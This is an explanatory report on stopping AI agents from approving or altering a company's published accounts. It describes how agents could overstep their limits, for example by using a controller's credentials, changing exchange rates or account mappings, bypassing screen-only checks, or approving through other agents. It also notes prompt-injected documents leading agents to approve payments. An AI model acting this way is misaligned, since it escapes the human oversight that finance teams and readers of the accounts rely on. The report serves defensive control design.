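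Scores have risen quickly since July. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now ranks first in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, meeting 71.5 percent of the criteria, while Gemini 4 Carbon meets 70.7 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 meets 70.4 percent. The current version has 100 tasks, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with July's. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

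People find this kind of work hard too. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience scored about 37 percent on four simplified tasks from the same family. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The model cost $0.21 per criterion met, and the accountants cost $10.35.

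Barton, who works at Mercor, warns against concluding that accountants are replaceable. The tasks began as attempts to make models fail, and doing well on them required close attention to instructions and files. One overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a company should always prefer a junior accountant's figures to an agent's.

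The same model did much worse when the answer depended on a company's own habits. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) asked 12 models to reconstruct 118 journal entries that seven real organizations had posted for crypto-asset transactions. Claude Opus 5 produced a fully acceptable entry in at least one of three attempts on only 46 percent of the tasks, and the best model, Kimi K3, did so on 57 percent.

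Most of the errors were in the choice of account. In each model's best attempt at each task, the amounts matched the organization's 97.8 percent of the time, but the most important account matched only 56.3 percent of the time. In the typical task, models had to choose from 569 accounts, and two identical receipts could belong in different accounts because they came from different trading strategies. Khattab and colleagues compared the models' answers with what each organization had recorded, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible alternatives. Recording crypto trades is also more complicated than recording most companies' bills.

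Even so, this is a problem for mandates that rely on amounts, because they check the part of the entry that models usually get right. A list of permitted accounts helps if the agent picks an account outside the list, but not if it picks the wrong one of four permitted accounts.

A rule that requires a supporting document may not catch entries that cite the wrong one. *FinBalance* (2026) is a test that uses artificial sets of invoices and other records. In one part of it, 52 percent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. A checker that only confirms that the agent attached a PDF would accept all of them. To catch the errors, it would have to find the invoice itself and compare the supplier, date and amount with the entry.

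These scores come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't show how often an agent gets routine entries wrong. An agent that records the same phone bill every month may almost never make a mistake. A company can estimate the error rate for its own entries by running the agent for a few months while a person approves everything. It can then limit the mandate to the kinds of entry the agent handled well.

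That evidence goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that a company should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the company retains changes materially. In one of Han's experiments on credit decisions, a routine update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan. Racioppi's mandates name the model and version they cover, so an update would require a new signature, provided the vendor tells its customers about it.

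### Estimates and classifications

Defenders of human-only approval reply that a rule can compare the fields of an entry but can't judge an estimate. Suppose a mandate lets an agent approve legal accruals of up to $50,000. If the agent swaps two digits and records the lawyers' $84,000 estimate as $48,000, the entry falls within the mandate and posts at once. The correct entry would have gone to the controller. An upper limit doesn't catch understated expenses, which are often more dangerous than overstated ones because they make profit look better.

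A company could add a rule that holds any accrual far from the recent average. But if legal fees usually run at about $50,000, the rule would pass a $48,000 accrual even in a month when the lawyers did unusually heavy work and the figure is too low, so somebody still has to read the lawyers' estimate.

Classification raises a similar problem. Suppose a company pays $9,000 for work on its roof. If the work was a repair, the whole cost reduces this year's profit. If it improved the building, the company records an asset and spreads the cost over several years. The supplier, date and amount are the same in both cases, so the checker has to interpret the description of the work to tell them apart, which is the kind of judgment that supporters of mandates wanted to keep out of it.

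Supporters can accept much of this. Gong and colleagues would send large, new or ambiguous proposals to a person who is independent of the mandate's owner. They also leave people to decide whether a limit is sensible. The strongest candidates for a mandate are therefore entries that a program can compare with an independent record, such as a bill that matches both a purchase order and a delivery note. Accruals for legal work would stay with the controller, however small.

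The two sides would still disagree about small estimates. A $600 accrual for electricity involves judgment, but an error in it will rarely matter, and a controller may only glance at it. Human-only approval is more useful for such estimates if a glance catches mistakes, and Anthropic's comparison of human and automated review helps show whether it does.

Mandates also depend on the company knowing who signed them. An agent that could sign in the controller's name could set its own limits. AP2 therefore requires a provider that signs mandates for its users to keep the signing key where the agent can't access it, or use it without going through the trusted screen. If an accounting system lets users change approval limits from an ordinary settings page, an agent working through the controller's login may be able to change them too.

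## Can the system tell a person from an agent?

If an agent can use the controller's login to change approval limits, it can probably also use it to approve an entry. Human-only approval therefore depends on the accounting system detecting when a request comes from software. The system has little information for doing this, because the server receives only a request with a credential attached, and it attributes anything sent with the controller's credential to the controller.

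*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper about verifying agents on the web, describes the same limit for websites. Logging in shows control of an account, but automated programs can also use valid credentials. A server that records an approval as a person's therefore assumes that only a person could have had the credential. That assumption is fairly safe if every agent has its own credentials, but it becomes less safe as agents borrow more of a person's access.

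### Agents with their own credentials

An agent with its own account, like Microsoft's Payables Agent, is easy to refuse, provided that an administrator registered the account as an agent's.

Vauchflow, a small service for issuing and redeeming vouchers, applies this idea well to one kind of key but badly to another. According to Vauchflow's *Agent approval queue*, a program with an "agent key" needs approval to create more than 100 vouchers at once or to start a campaign. The service holds each such request for up to 15 minutes and drops it if nobody at the customer's organization approves it by then. The program can't use its agent key to approve anything in the queue.

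Vauchflow treats requests made with a "secret key" as "human-initiated server traffic" and carries them out at once, without review. The key can also be used to approve or reject requests that are waiting for review. But a secret key is a string of characters that a developer might keep in a settings file, so using one doesn't show that a person started the request. If somebody gave an agent the secret key by mistake, the agent's requests would go through without review, and it could approve other agents' requests.

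According to *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, static keys of this kind don't prove identity. Vauchflow already allows approvals through its dashboard as an alternative, so it could fix the problem by accepting them only from someone logged in there. An accounting system that followed fail-safe defaults would avoid the same mistake.

### Agents that inherit a person's permissions

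Many accounting systems let an agent do whatever the person it works for can do, an arrangement known as inherited permissions. This is convenient because the company has already decided what each employee may do. But an agent working for someone who approves entries may then be able to approve them too.

Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies* explains that the tools NetSuite provides to outside AI agents run with the same permissions as the NetSuite user. No user has access until an administrator adds the MCP permission to a role, and each user must consent to each agent. NetSuite logs every use of the tools and blocks them under administrator roles and other roles with full permissions. Oracle's *Required Features and Permissions* says this block is meant to prevent unwanted results if the security of the outside AI client is at risk.

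The restriction on administrators doesn't protect the $48,000 accrual, because a controller can approve entries without being an administrator. If the controller's role includes both approval and MCP access, and the company has installed a tool that can approve entries, the agent can approve the accrual. Oracle warns that hidden instructions in a document, or something the model made up, could lead an agent to make payments or grant approvals without the user's explicit intent. It suggests choosing agents that ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the agent's software would still be responsible for that check.

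A NetSuite customer can do better by using roles. One user can have several, so the controller could have one role for working at the screen, with approval permission but no MCP access, and another for the assistant, with MCP access but no approval permission. Oracle similarly advises customers to create separate roles for different tools and to keep MCP access away from highly privileged users. It has also disabled the "Run as role" option for these tools, which should help keep the assistant from using the approving role.

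Under this arrangement, NetSuite only has to distinguish the connector from the ordinary screens, which is much easier than working out whether a person or an agent sent a particular request. The weakness is that the restriction applies only to agents that use the connector.

DualEntry, another accounting system, also ties an agent's access to the user's role. According to DualEntry's *MCP Server*, users sign in with the same credentials as for the dashboard, and each of the 15 tools checks the user's permissions before it runs. None of the tools approves anything, so a finance team might conclude that an agent can only draft.

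The agent can post entries with the `save_record` tool, which requires only permission to create that type of record. DualEntry's *Post a Period-End Accrual from Claude* warns that the tool "posts a real record immediately". No draft, preview or confirmation prompt comes between Claude deciding to call the tool and the entry reaching the ledger, so Claude could draft, approve and post the $48,000 accrual in one call.

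DualEntry tells users to have Claude show the entry as a table before posting it, and to treat "post it" as an irreversible instruction. This is sensible advice, but it depends on the model following the conversation correctly. DualEntry's guide warns that if the user doesn't ask to see the arithmetic first, Claude may look up accounts and post straight away. Anyone who wants a preview can use DualEntry's built-in assistant, which proposes an entry and leaves the user to post it.

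DualEntry's marketing page *Introducing the DualEntry MCP Server* (Abaza, last updated August 2026) instead described a "draft-first" process in which nothing posts until the user approves. It listed separate tools for creating and validating a draft. Neither tool appears in DualEntry's current list, and the company last changed the accrual guide on November 25, so the guide is probably the better description of the product. Even in the August version, it seems that the user gave approval in the conversation and the agent then called `save_record`.

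A customer may be able to restore the missing step with an approval workflow. DualEntry's *Post and Reverse Accruals*, which covers work in the dashboard, explains that saving an entry posts it immediately unless an active approval workflow applies, in which case the entry stays in draft until it passes every approval stage. The guide for Claude doesn't mention this exception. A company could test whether it applies to Claude by setting up a workflow for accruals and asking Claude to save one for a dollar.

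### Tokens that name the person and the agent

An accounting system could let agents work for people and still recognize the agents if the token named both the person and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another. The new token can use delegation, which keeps the agent's identity separate from the person's, or impersonation, which doesn't.

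With delegation, the part of the token that identifies the parties might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "controller",
  "act": { "sub": "closing-agent" }
}
```

As in Microsoft's Entra tokens, the subject ("sub") is the person and the actor ("act") is the agent. The approval endpoint could refuse this token because its actor is an agent, and the agent could still create drafts for the controller.

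With impersonation, the token has no "act" field. Token Protocol Explorer's *Token Exchange Impersonation* notes that this token is indistinguishable from one the user obtained directly, so the server can't refuse the agent's approval or list the agent as a preparer. The log shows the controller as the approver, and an auditor can't later separate the agent's approvals from the controller's. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation for this reason.

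A token that names both the person and the agent can still allow too much. *Access Control for Ambient Agents*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, describes an agent that watches a share price overnight for an investor named Alice, who must approve any trade over $1,000. The agent's own token lets it read prices but not trade, so when the price falls and the agent tries to buy, the server refuses. The agent then requests permission from the identity server, which emails Alice a description of the purchase of 38 shares. Alice logs in and approves it, and the agent receives a token that names her as the subject and the agent as the actor.

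The agent writes the wording of that message, and the new token lets it trade in general rather than make only that one trade. The tutorial's permission check wouldn't stop the agent from buying a different number of shares. The trade also appears in the system's logs under Alice's name. If an accounting system worked this way, the controller might approve a $48,000 accrual on their phone, and the agent could then use the new token to approve something else. A safer system would record the controller's decision on the phone as an approval bound to that accrual, and would reject any approval made with the agent's token.

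Identity software companies also put the agent's name in different fields. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a security analyst sent an agent to investigate a server. Okta wanted the records to show the person and the agent together, and all seven log events included the analyst's user ID. But the token identified the agent in a field called "cid", whereas WSO2 uses "act". An accounting system that checked only "act" could mistake a token like Okta's for one the analyst was using directly.

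*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. They also don't classify actors by type, which matters because an actor isn't always an agent. When the controller clicks "approve" on a web page, a separate service may pass the request to the ledger and appear as the actor. A ledger that refused every token with an actor would then block the controller's approval, and one that accepted them all would let agents approve changes.

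Until vendors agree on the fields, the accounting system could accept approvals only from tokens issued to its own web page or phone app after a direct login. This is a fail-safe rule, like refusing accounts whose kind is blank. It would block agents that connect with any other token, including an impersonation token issued to their own software, but it wouldn't block an agent using the web page itself.

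### What a passkey shows

A controller who logs in each morning may leave the session open all day. The accounting system can make that session less useful to an agent by requiring fresh authentication (new proof of identity) at the moment of approval.

A passkey is the usual way to do this. As with Schrock's receipts, the controller's device signs with a private key that never leaves the controller's side. For each approval the server sends a new random number, called a challenge, and the device signs it after someone responds to a prompt.

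The standard behind passkeys, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), is usually known as WebAuthn. The device's answer includes two signals about the person, which web.dev, Google's site for web developers, explains in plain terms:

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | Someone interacted with the device | Who it was |
| User verification | The right person was there, usually because of a fingerprint, face scan or PIN | What that person meant to approve |

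User verification is optional, so an accounting system that requires it must request it and check that the response confirms it. The server also has to trust the device or passkey software to report both signals accurately, and anyone who knows the PIN can pass verification.

Neither signal shows that the controller read the entry. Tim Cappalli, an editor of the standard, was asked whether user verification lets people be sure what they're authenticating and to whom, and replied, "No, it does not." Suppose an AI assistant on the controller's laptop has the accrual open when a fingerprint prompt appears. The controller has already logged in to several systems that morning, assumes this is another login, and touches the sensor. Both signals are accurate, and the server records a human approval of an entry the controller has never seen.

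The accounting system should at least limit that mistake to one entry. It can store the accrual's hash with the challenge and accept the signed answer only for that version. If the fingerprint instead unlocked approvals for the next 15 minutes, one careless touch could allow every entry in the queue to be approved.

Asking for a fingerprint for every entry would be tedious for a controller who approves 400 a day, since the prompts alone would take 33 minutes at five seconds each. The controller could approve a batch with one fingerprint if the stored hash covered the whole list, though it would be easier to approve a long list without reading it.

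Passkeys are useful against an agent that has copied a token or is working overnight, because nobody is there to respond to the prompt. NIST also recommends tying a token to a cryptographic key held by the program that requested it, so that a thief who copies the token to another machine can't use it. This doesn't distinguish the controller from an agent on the same laptop with access to the same key.

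### Agents that operate a browser

Agents are hardest to recognize when they use the accounting system's ordinary web pages. Such an agent reads the screen, types and clicks in a browser where the controller has already logged in. It doesn't need a tool client or a token of its own, and its requests arrive in the controller's session. South warns that these agents bypass the controls companies built for programs. NetSuite's separate role for the assistant wouldn't help, because the browser is using the controller's full role.

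A server can still look for signs of software in how a visitor uses the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people, while the technical details of the browser were of limited help. Wang's system detected all seven agents, and the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large internet services company, detected one.

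In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six agent systems with 100 percent accuracy by combining behavior with details of the network connection. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that detectors with only two categories, human and bot, misclassified 30 to 39 percent of agents as human. Adding a third category for AI agents eliminated these errors.

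These results suggest that websites could recognize many more agents than they do now, but they give less reason to think a detector would work on approvals. Wang's visitors booked flights and shopped, which gave the detector plenty of behavior to measure, while approving an accrual may take one click. The tests also covered particular agents at one point in time, so a perfect score doesn't show how well a detector would handle next year's versions. A detector might also mistake a person for an agent and refuse, for example, a controller who uses dictation or accessibility software.

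Detection would therefore work better as a warning than as a final check. If a session looked automated, the accounting system could ask the controller to approve the entry on another device. This would delay a wrongly flagged person by about a minute while giving an agent a second obstacle to get past.

An agent may also run on the controller's own computer. NIST warns that giving an agent a person's local account lets it impersonate that person with broad access. The agent may be able to reach the browser, saved logins and files, so the company can't assume that anything on the computer's screen came from the controller. The company could give the agent a separate account or a sandbox, but the accounting system's vendor can't control whether its customers do so.

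### Separate screens, signed agents and the law

The most direct solution is for the controller to approve entries on a device the agent can't operate. The accounting system would send each entry to the controller's phone, display the accounts and amounts from its own records, and require a passkey stored on that phone. An agent on the laptop could request approval but couldn't give it or change what the controller saw.

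This works only if the agent has no access to the second device. An approval link sent by email offers little separation if the agent can open the mailbox and the browser is already logged in. Phones run AI assistants too, so a company worried about that might prefer a small dedicated device with its own screen. Such a device would be a nuisance to use for 400 entries a day but easy to use once a month to publish the accounts.

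Agent makers could also help by having their software identify itself. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its web requests and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. Cloudflare already recognizes some signed agents. If the controller's browser assistant signed its requests, the accounting system could refuse its approvals even though they arrived in the controller's session.

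A signature identifies an agent that provides one, but a missing signature doesn't show that a person sent the request. Checking for signatures would still prevent many honest mistakes, since a company using a well-known assistant usually isn't trying to hide it. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that an ordinary script could use an agent's authenticated identity. That wouldn't matter for human-only approval, because the accounting system should refuse scripts as well.

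Some makers may not want their agents to be identifiable. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorized to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label its browser assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

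In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction restricting an AI assistant's access to its site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court thought the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if customers had let it into their accounts. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the appeals court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customers were the ones accessing Amazon's computers.

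The decision concerned a preliminary injunction and one set of facts, and it didn't address who has approved a company's accounts. But it makes the CFAA a doubtful basis for requiring agents to identify themselves. A new law or an accounting vendor's contracts could create that duty, which would give agent makers a reason to comply and a company some recourse if they didn't. The server would still need a technical way to recognize an agent that broke the rule.

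### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to work out how organizations should identify agents, but it hasn't yet produced its practical guide. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center asked for comments on basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should change with each task, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent.

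The paper received more than 600 responses. *Back to the Future*, which draws on them, recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them. It says this is likely to be harder for an organization that deals with consumers, because it has little control over consumers' agents and may struggle to tell an agent from a human. A cloud accounting vendor is in much the same position when customers use their own AI assistants. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, is looking at agent authenticators that would be linked to a user's identity, but NIST describes the work as in its early phases.

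In September, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These address stolen tokens, which is a different problem from a controller willingly sharing a login with an assistant.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles in October, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. An accounting system that followed these principles could refuse an agent's approval, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet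 all ten.

The NCCoE plans to test the principles with commercially available products in business and consumer settings, then publish a guide with example designs. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November 10, still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The page lists the project as soliciting comments, and the NCCoE is releasing material and reviewing feedback as it goes.

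## Does the refusal cover every route to the published figures?

Even if the accounting system always recognizes the agent and refuses its approvals, the agent could still alter the accounts by changing a number that feeds into them and needs no approval. Refusing approvals protects the published figures only if there is no other way to change what readers see.

Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every attempt to use or change something protected must pass through the check that governs it, even during repairs and maintenance. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent, including the model, the code that drives it and any process they start, has no other way to act. Credential confinement blocks direct calls to the posting service, but a published figure depends on much more than posted entries.

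Blocking one function often leaves an agent other ways to get the same result. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out which ones three coding tools could bring about in 13 configurations. OpenCode has a planning mode that restricts the main agent's use of the normal file-editing function. In that mode, the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary mode, because it could run operating system commands. The planning mode in Google's Gemini CLI removed those commands too, and 76 outcomes were possible in it, compared with 552 in the tool's other modes.

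A finance team wants to prevent outcomes such as the profit in the directors' report changing without a person's approval, and several kinds of route can lead to that.

### Checks that exist only on the screen

Some accounting controls run only when a person uses the accounting system's ordinary screens. Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026), in *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, an article for the accounting firm PwC, argue that screens have enforced many financial controls for 30 years, including validation, approval routing and dual-entry checks. They write that when a company connects another program directly to its accounting system, approval chains get skipped and the errors surface months later. They don't say how often this happens, and PwC sells advice on controls, but software vendors' documentation shows how approvals can be skipped.

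Suppose the $48,000 accrual arrives as a line in an imported file. Oracle's *Why Workflows Behave Differently During CSV Imports* warns that imports into NetSuite can bypass workflow steps, depending on the customer's setup. One cause is that certain triggers work only in the user interface (Viray, 2022, *Applying Workflows on Records Created From CSV Import*). The remedy is to use server-side triggers and enable workflows for imports. A cautious company would also let imports create only drafts.

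According to Microsoft, Business Central's programming interface (API) has its own action for posting a batch of journal entries, so a company that has tested the "post" button still has to test that action. A type of record may also lack an approval step. Microsoft only this year extended Business Central's approval workflows to item journals, which record changes in stock. Those changes can affect profit, since writing off $30,000 of stock lowers it as much as a $30,000 repair bill does.

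Auditors have recently moved toward testing controls through the screen. Stone and colleagues think this made sense while people did the work but leaves the controls untested for agents. They propose posting a journal entry through the API and confirming that the approval control fires. They write that a company that has never done this does "not know that it fires". They also want "interface parity", meaning that each control applies equally to the screen, the API, agents, batch jobs and direct access to the database.

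The argument does not depend on figures for how often controls fail. A test of one path is evidence about another only if both run the same check, and someone has to verify that they do. Giving every path the same checks also extends only the rules that the software already has. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a study of an agent working in a live business system, found that the software enforced some validation rules but left most of the business logic to the agent.

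### Settings and reference data

An agent that can raise an approval limit doesn't need to split a bill to stay under it. In *AI Agents Are the New Privileged User*, Mesher describes an administrator who can't approve invoices but can edit the workflow so that invoices under $50,000 skip approval. Her role hasn't changed, so an audit for conflicting roles would find nothing. Mesher's employer, Savant, sells software to control such changes, but the fault doesn't depend on whose software a company buys.

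The remedy is to require approval for changes to the approval rules, just as for changes to the financial records. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) recommends requiring approval for changes to thresholds, routing rules and agents' prompts, with one person writing each change and another approving it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing approval rules, assumes that an agent can't change policy, register trusted values or issue approvals.

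*Agenra* also identifies a problem that no check on the request itself can solve. If a trusted directory contains the wrong address, the monitor will follow its rules correctly and send the message to the wrong place. The same can happen with supplier bank details. The controller might approve a $12,000 payment to the lawyers, with the right name and amount, a day after somebody changed their account number. Uniqus Consultech would not let the agent that processes invoices edit supplier records. A person would independently verify any new bank details, and the company would hold the change before the next payment run.

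Account mappings are easier to overlook. A mapping assigns each ledger account to a line of a report. If somebody moves legal fees from "operating costs" to "one-off items", operating profit rises by the whole balance of the account, but the ledger doesn't change. Uniqus Consultech recommends comparing record counts and control totals whenever data moves between systems. That would catch a missing account but not one that had only moved to another line, because the totals would still agree, so a person needs to approve the mapping change as well.

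### A $300,000 change with no journal entry

Suppose a US company has a European subsidiary whose customers owe it €5 million. To combine the two sets of books, NetSuite multiplies the subsidiary's balance by a rate in its table of consolidated exchange rates, as Oracle explains. At $1.10 to the euro, the balance is $5.5 million. If an agent changes the rate to 1.16, the balance becomes $5.8 million:

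€5,000,000 × (1.16 − 1.10) = $300,000.

Editing consolidated exchange rates can change the accounts without anyone posting an entry, so nothing enters the approval queue. According to Oracle's *Editing Consolidated Exchange Rates*, a user with full Currency permission can edit these rates for any period that isn't closed. An administrator might give an agent that permission so it can help with the month-end close, without thinking of it as a power to change the accounts.

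The effect on the rest of the accounts depends on whether the agent changes the current, average or historical rate in NetSuite's table. The current rate also applies to the subsidiary's liabilities, so €3 million of liabilities would rise by $180,000, and the remaining $120,000 would normally go to equity, not profit. Changing the average rate does affect profit. A subsidiary that earned €400,000 in March would appear to have earned $464,000 instead of $440,000.

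The gap closes if the company allows a rate into the published accounts only when a person has approved it or a fixed calculation has produced it from a source that a person approved. To do this, the company would remove the agent's Currency permission and let it propose a rate, with its source, for the controller to accept. Approval of the finished accounts should also cover the rates, so that changing a rate later invalidates the approval. NetSuite's lock on closed periods offers limited protection, because March is usually still open while the company prepares its March accounts.

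Suppose the company has ten foreign subsidiaries with three rates each. Approving every rate separately would add 30 approvals a month, or an hour's work at two minutes each. Oracle's *Calculating Consolidated Exchange Rates Automatically* explains that NetSuite can calculate the rates during the close, which would avoid most of this work. If people override three rates in a typical month, the controller has three extra approvals, which take six minutes. Automatic calculation won't eliminate overrides, which Paule says in *Editing Consolidated Exchange Rates* are often necessary at month end to meet audit requirements or accounting standards. It also skips any subsidiary that the user running it can't access, so somebody should check that no rate is out of date.

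The company could reduce the work further by accepting any rate within 1 percent of a published one and holding the rest, which would stop the change to 1.16. But 1 percent of $5.5 million is $55,000, more than the legal accrual that the controller has to approve.

Having the controller approve the finished accounts would satisfy the publishing rule, but the controller would see customer debts of $5.8 million and might have no reason to suspect the rate. The approval screen could help by listing every rate, mapping and setting that has changed since last month, with the dollar effect of each change.

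### Recurring entries, drafts and spreadsheets

One approval of a recurring entry covers many postings. If an approved template records $20,000 of rent and an agent later edits it to $2,000, the next entry could post at the new amount under the old approval. The approval should therefore cover only one version of the template and have an end date. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, similarly lets only humans approve a "recipe", a procedure that agents can reuse. If a template uses a formula, such as a bonus accrual of 5 percent of sales, the sales figure needs protection too.

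Reports can include entries that nobody has approved. Sage Intacct's *Include unposted journal entries in General Ledger reports* describes an option for accountants to see the effect of entries before posting them. When approvals are switched on, they can choose to include draft, submitted, partially approved and even declined entries, according to Sage Intacct's *General Ledger*. Microsoft's *Trial balance with transactional detail report* explains that Dynamics 365 can also include chosen unposted transactions in a provisional trial balance (a list of account balances).

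Sage Intacct adds a column showing each entry's state, so a careful reader can spot the drafts. But if an employee copies only the total into the directors' report, an agent that can only draft entries will have changed the published legal fees by $48,000. The publishing function should accept only reports built from posted entries. Sage Intacct's consolidation books already contain only fully posted entries.

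Spreadsheets take the figures outside the accounting system. A finance team might export the ledger, add some staff numbers and ask an agent to tidy the workbook before it goes to the directors. If the agent changes a formula so that total costs omit one row, the directors will see the wrong profit even though the ledger is correct. The server can compare the totals in the finished file with the ledger, and the checker can release only the file that the controller approved. A small company that emails its spreadsheet to the bank has no checker, so it should at least prevent the agent from sending the email.

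### Administrators and other agents

Every accounting system needs a way to make emergency repairs. Suppose the posting service crashes on the last night of the close, leaving 200 entries half processed, and an administrator uses an emergency account to fix their status in the database. If the administrator has an agent do the repair, the agent can mark entries as posted. The company could open the emergency account only to a named person, for an hour, with a second person's consent. It could then block publication until somebody has compared the repaired entries with their approvals.

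Some companies might have one agent check another's entries, which is a useful extra test but isn't human approval. Kovrr, a risk-management software company, points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". An accounting system that only compares the preparer's name with the approver's would accept a second agent's approval, which Jing describes as self-approval.

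A rule that requires "two approvers" has to specify that at least one is a person, because counting participants doesn't distinguish a human reviewer from a language model. Chen and colleagues compared two modes of OpenAI's Codex in which 279 outcomes needed both the agent and a reviewer. The reviewer was a person in one mode and a language model in the other, but both modes got the same score for separation.

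Adding agents may not separate duties. Chen and colleagues found that some agents created by the main agent could independently do everything the main agent could. They call this replicating authority rather than separating it. The reverse problem arises when each agent has only modest permissions. One agent might add a supplier, another enter a bill and a third schedule the payment, and together they would pay a supplier nobody has checked. Kovrr notes that no single permission would look wrong in a review.

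*L3M* limits how authority spreads by letting an agent grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. For accounting, a simpler rule is that no agent can hold or pass on the power to approve. The company still has to choose a point in the chain where a person must act. For payments, a good point is when a new supplier is added.

### Testing coverage in a copy of the system

A finance team can check its coverage by starting with one published figure and working backward. It lists every input, notes who can change each one, and then logs in to a test copy as the agent and attempts each change the agent shouldn't be able to make. For legal fees and the euro balance, the list might look like this:

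| Input | Who may change it | Change to attempt as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Posted entries | The checker | Post an unapproved accrual |
| Approval rules | An administrator, with a second person's approval | Raise the limit below which entries skip approval |
| Exchange rates | The controller or the automatic calculation | Change the euro rate from 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Account mapping | The controller | Move legal fees to another line |
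| Recurring entries | The controller | Edit an approved template |
| Report settings | The controller | Include drafts in the directors' report |
| Finished file | Nobody, once approved | Replace the file |

The team should try adding, changing and deleting each input through the screen, the API, file imports and the agent's tool client. Seven inputs, three actions and four interfaces give 84 attempts, though some combinations won't exist. After each attempt, the team should check that the server refused the request and that the published figure stayed the same. It should also repeat the request using an authorized person's account, to confirm that the server didn't refuse it simply because it was badly formed. The team should run these tests on a copy of the system that has the same settings as the live one but no connection to the bank.

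Jing's tests of a system for controlling agents show why it matters to test deletion. Jing had assumed that if the system blocked an agent from writing to a location, it would also block deletion there, but in one test the agent deleted a file on another drive without any error. In a ledger, deleting the $48,000 accrual changes profit as much as adding it did. Jing's tests also uncovered four defects in the system's code that design reviews had missed.

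Listing the routes can reveal gaps before any testing. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes an operating system with a built-in check on agents' actions. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the check covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. When Son rebuilt the test and listed the paths, he found 59, six of which reached protected resources without passing through the check. *Metis* (2026), which describes another such check, concludes that a check must report which paths it covers, because tools with equivalent effects can go through different checks.

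The test checks only the routes on the list. The team can look for missing inputs by recalculating the published figure from the listed inputs and investigating any difference. This would expose a forgotten spreadsheet adjustment, but not an unused setting that could change the figure next month. The team should therefore repeat the exercise whenever the vendor updates the software or somebody gives the agent a new tool.

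### Whether a wider refusal leaves the agent anything to do

Almost everything an agent does could affect the accounts. If the company refuses every action that might influence a published figure, it will eventually have to refuse drafts, since a draft influences the controller. Even Jing's narrower system refused six of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1 percent. Jing attributes this to two parts of the system having different rules about which folders the agent could use, so one part blocked tasks the other had allowed. An accounting system could have the same problem if its approval rules let an agent prepare a consolidation but its database permissions didn't let the agent save it.

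The company can avoid refusing everything by allowing changes that a person will approve before they affect the accounts. This permits draft accruals and proposed exchange rates, but not edits to the live rate table. The agent can still read the ledger, find the rate and prepare the consolidation, so it loses only the ability to put its proposals into effect.

*Kairos* (2026) makes a related argument about monitors that can only allow or refuse an agent's action. Such a monitor has to decide at once, often without enough information, so it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. Holding the action until somebody can decide is a third option. If an agent proposes a euro rate at nine in the evening, the server can hold the proposal until the controller arrives in the morning, while the agent continues with a draft consolidation that uses the provisional rate.

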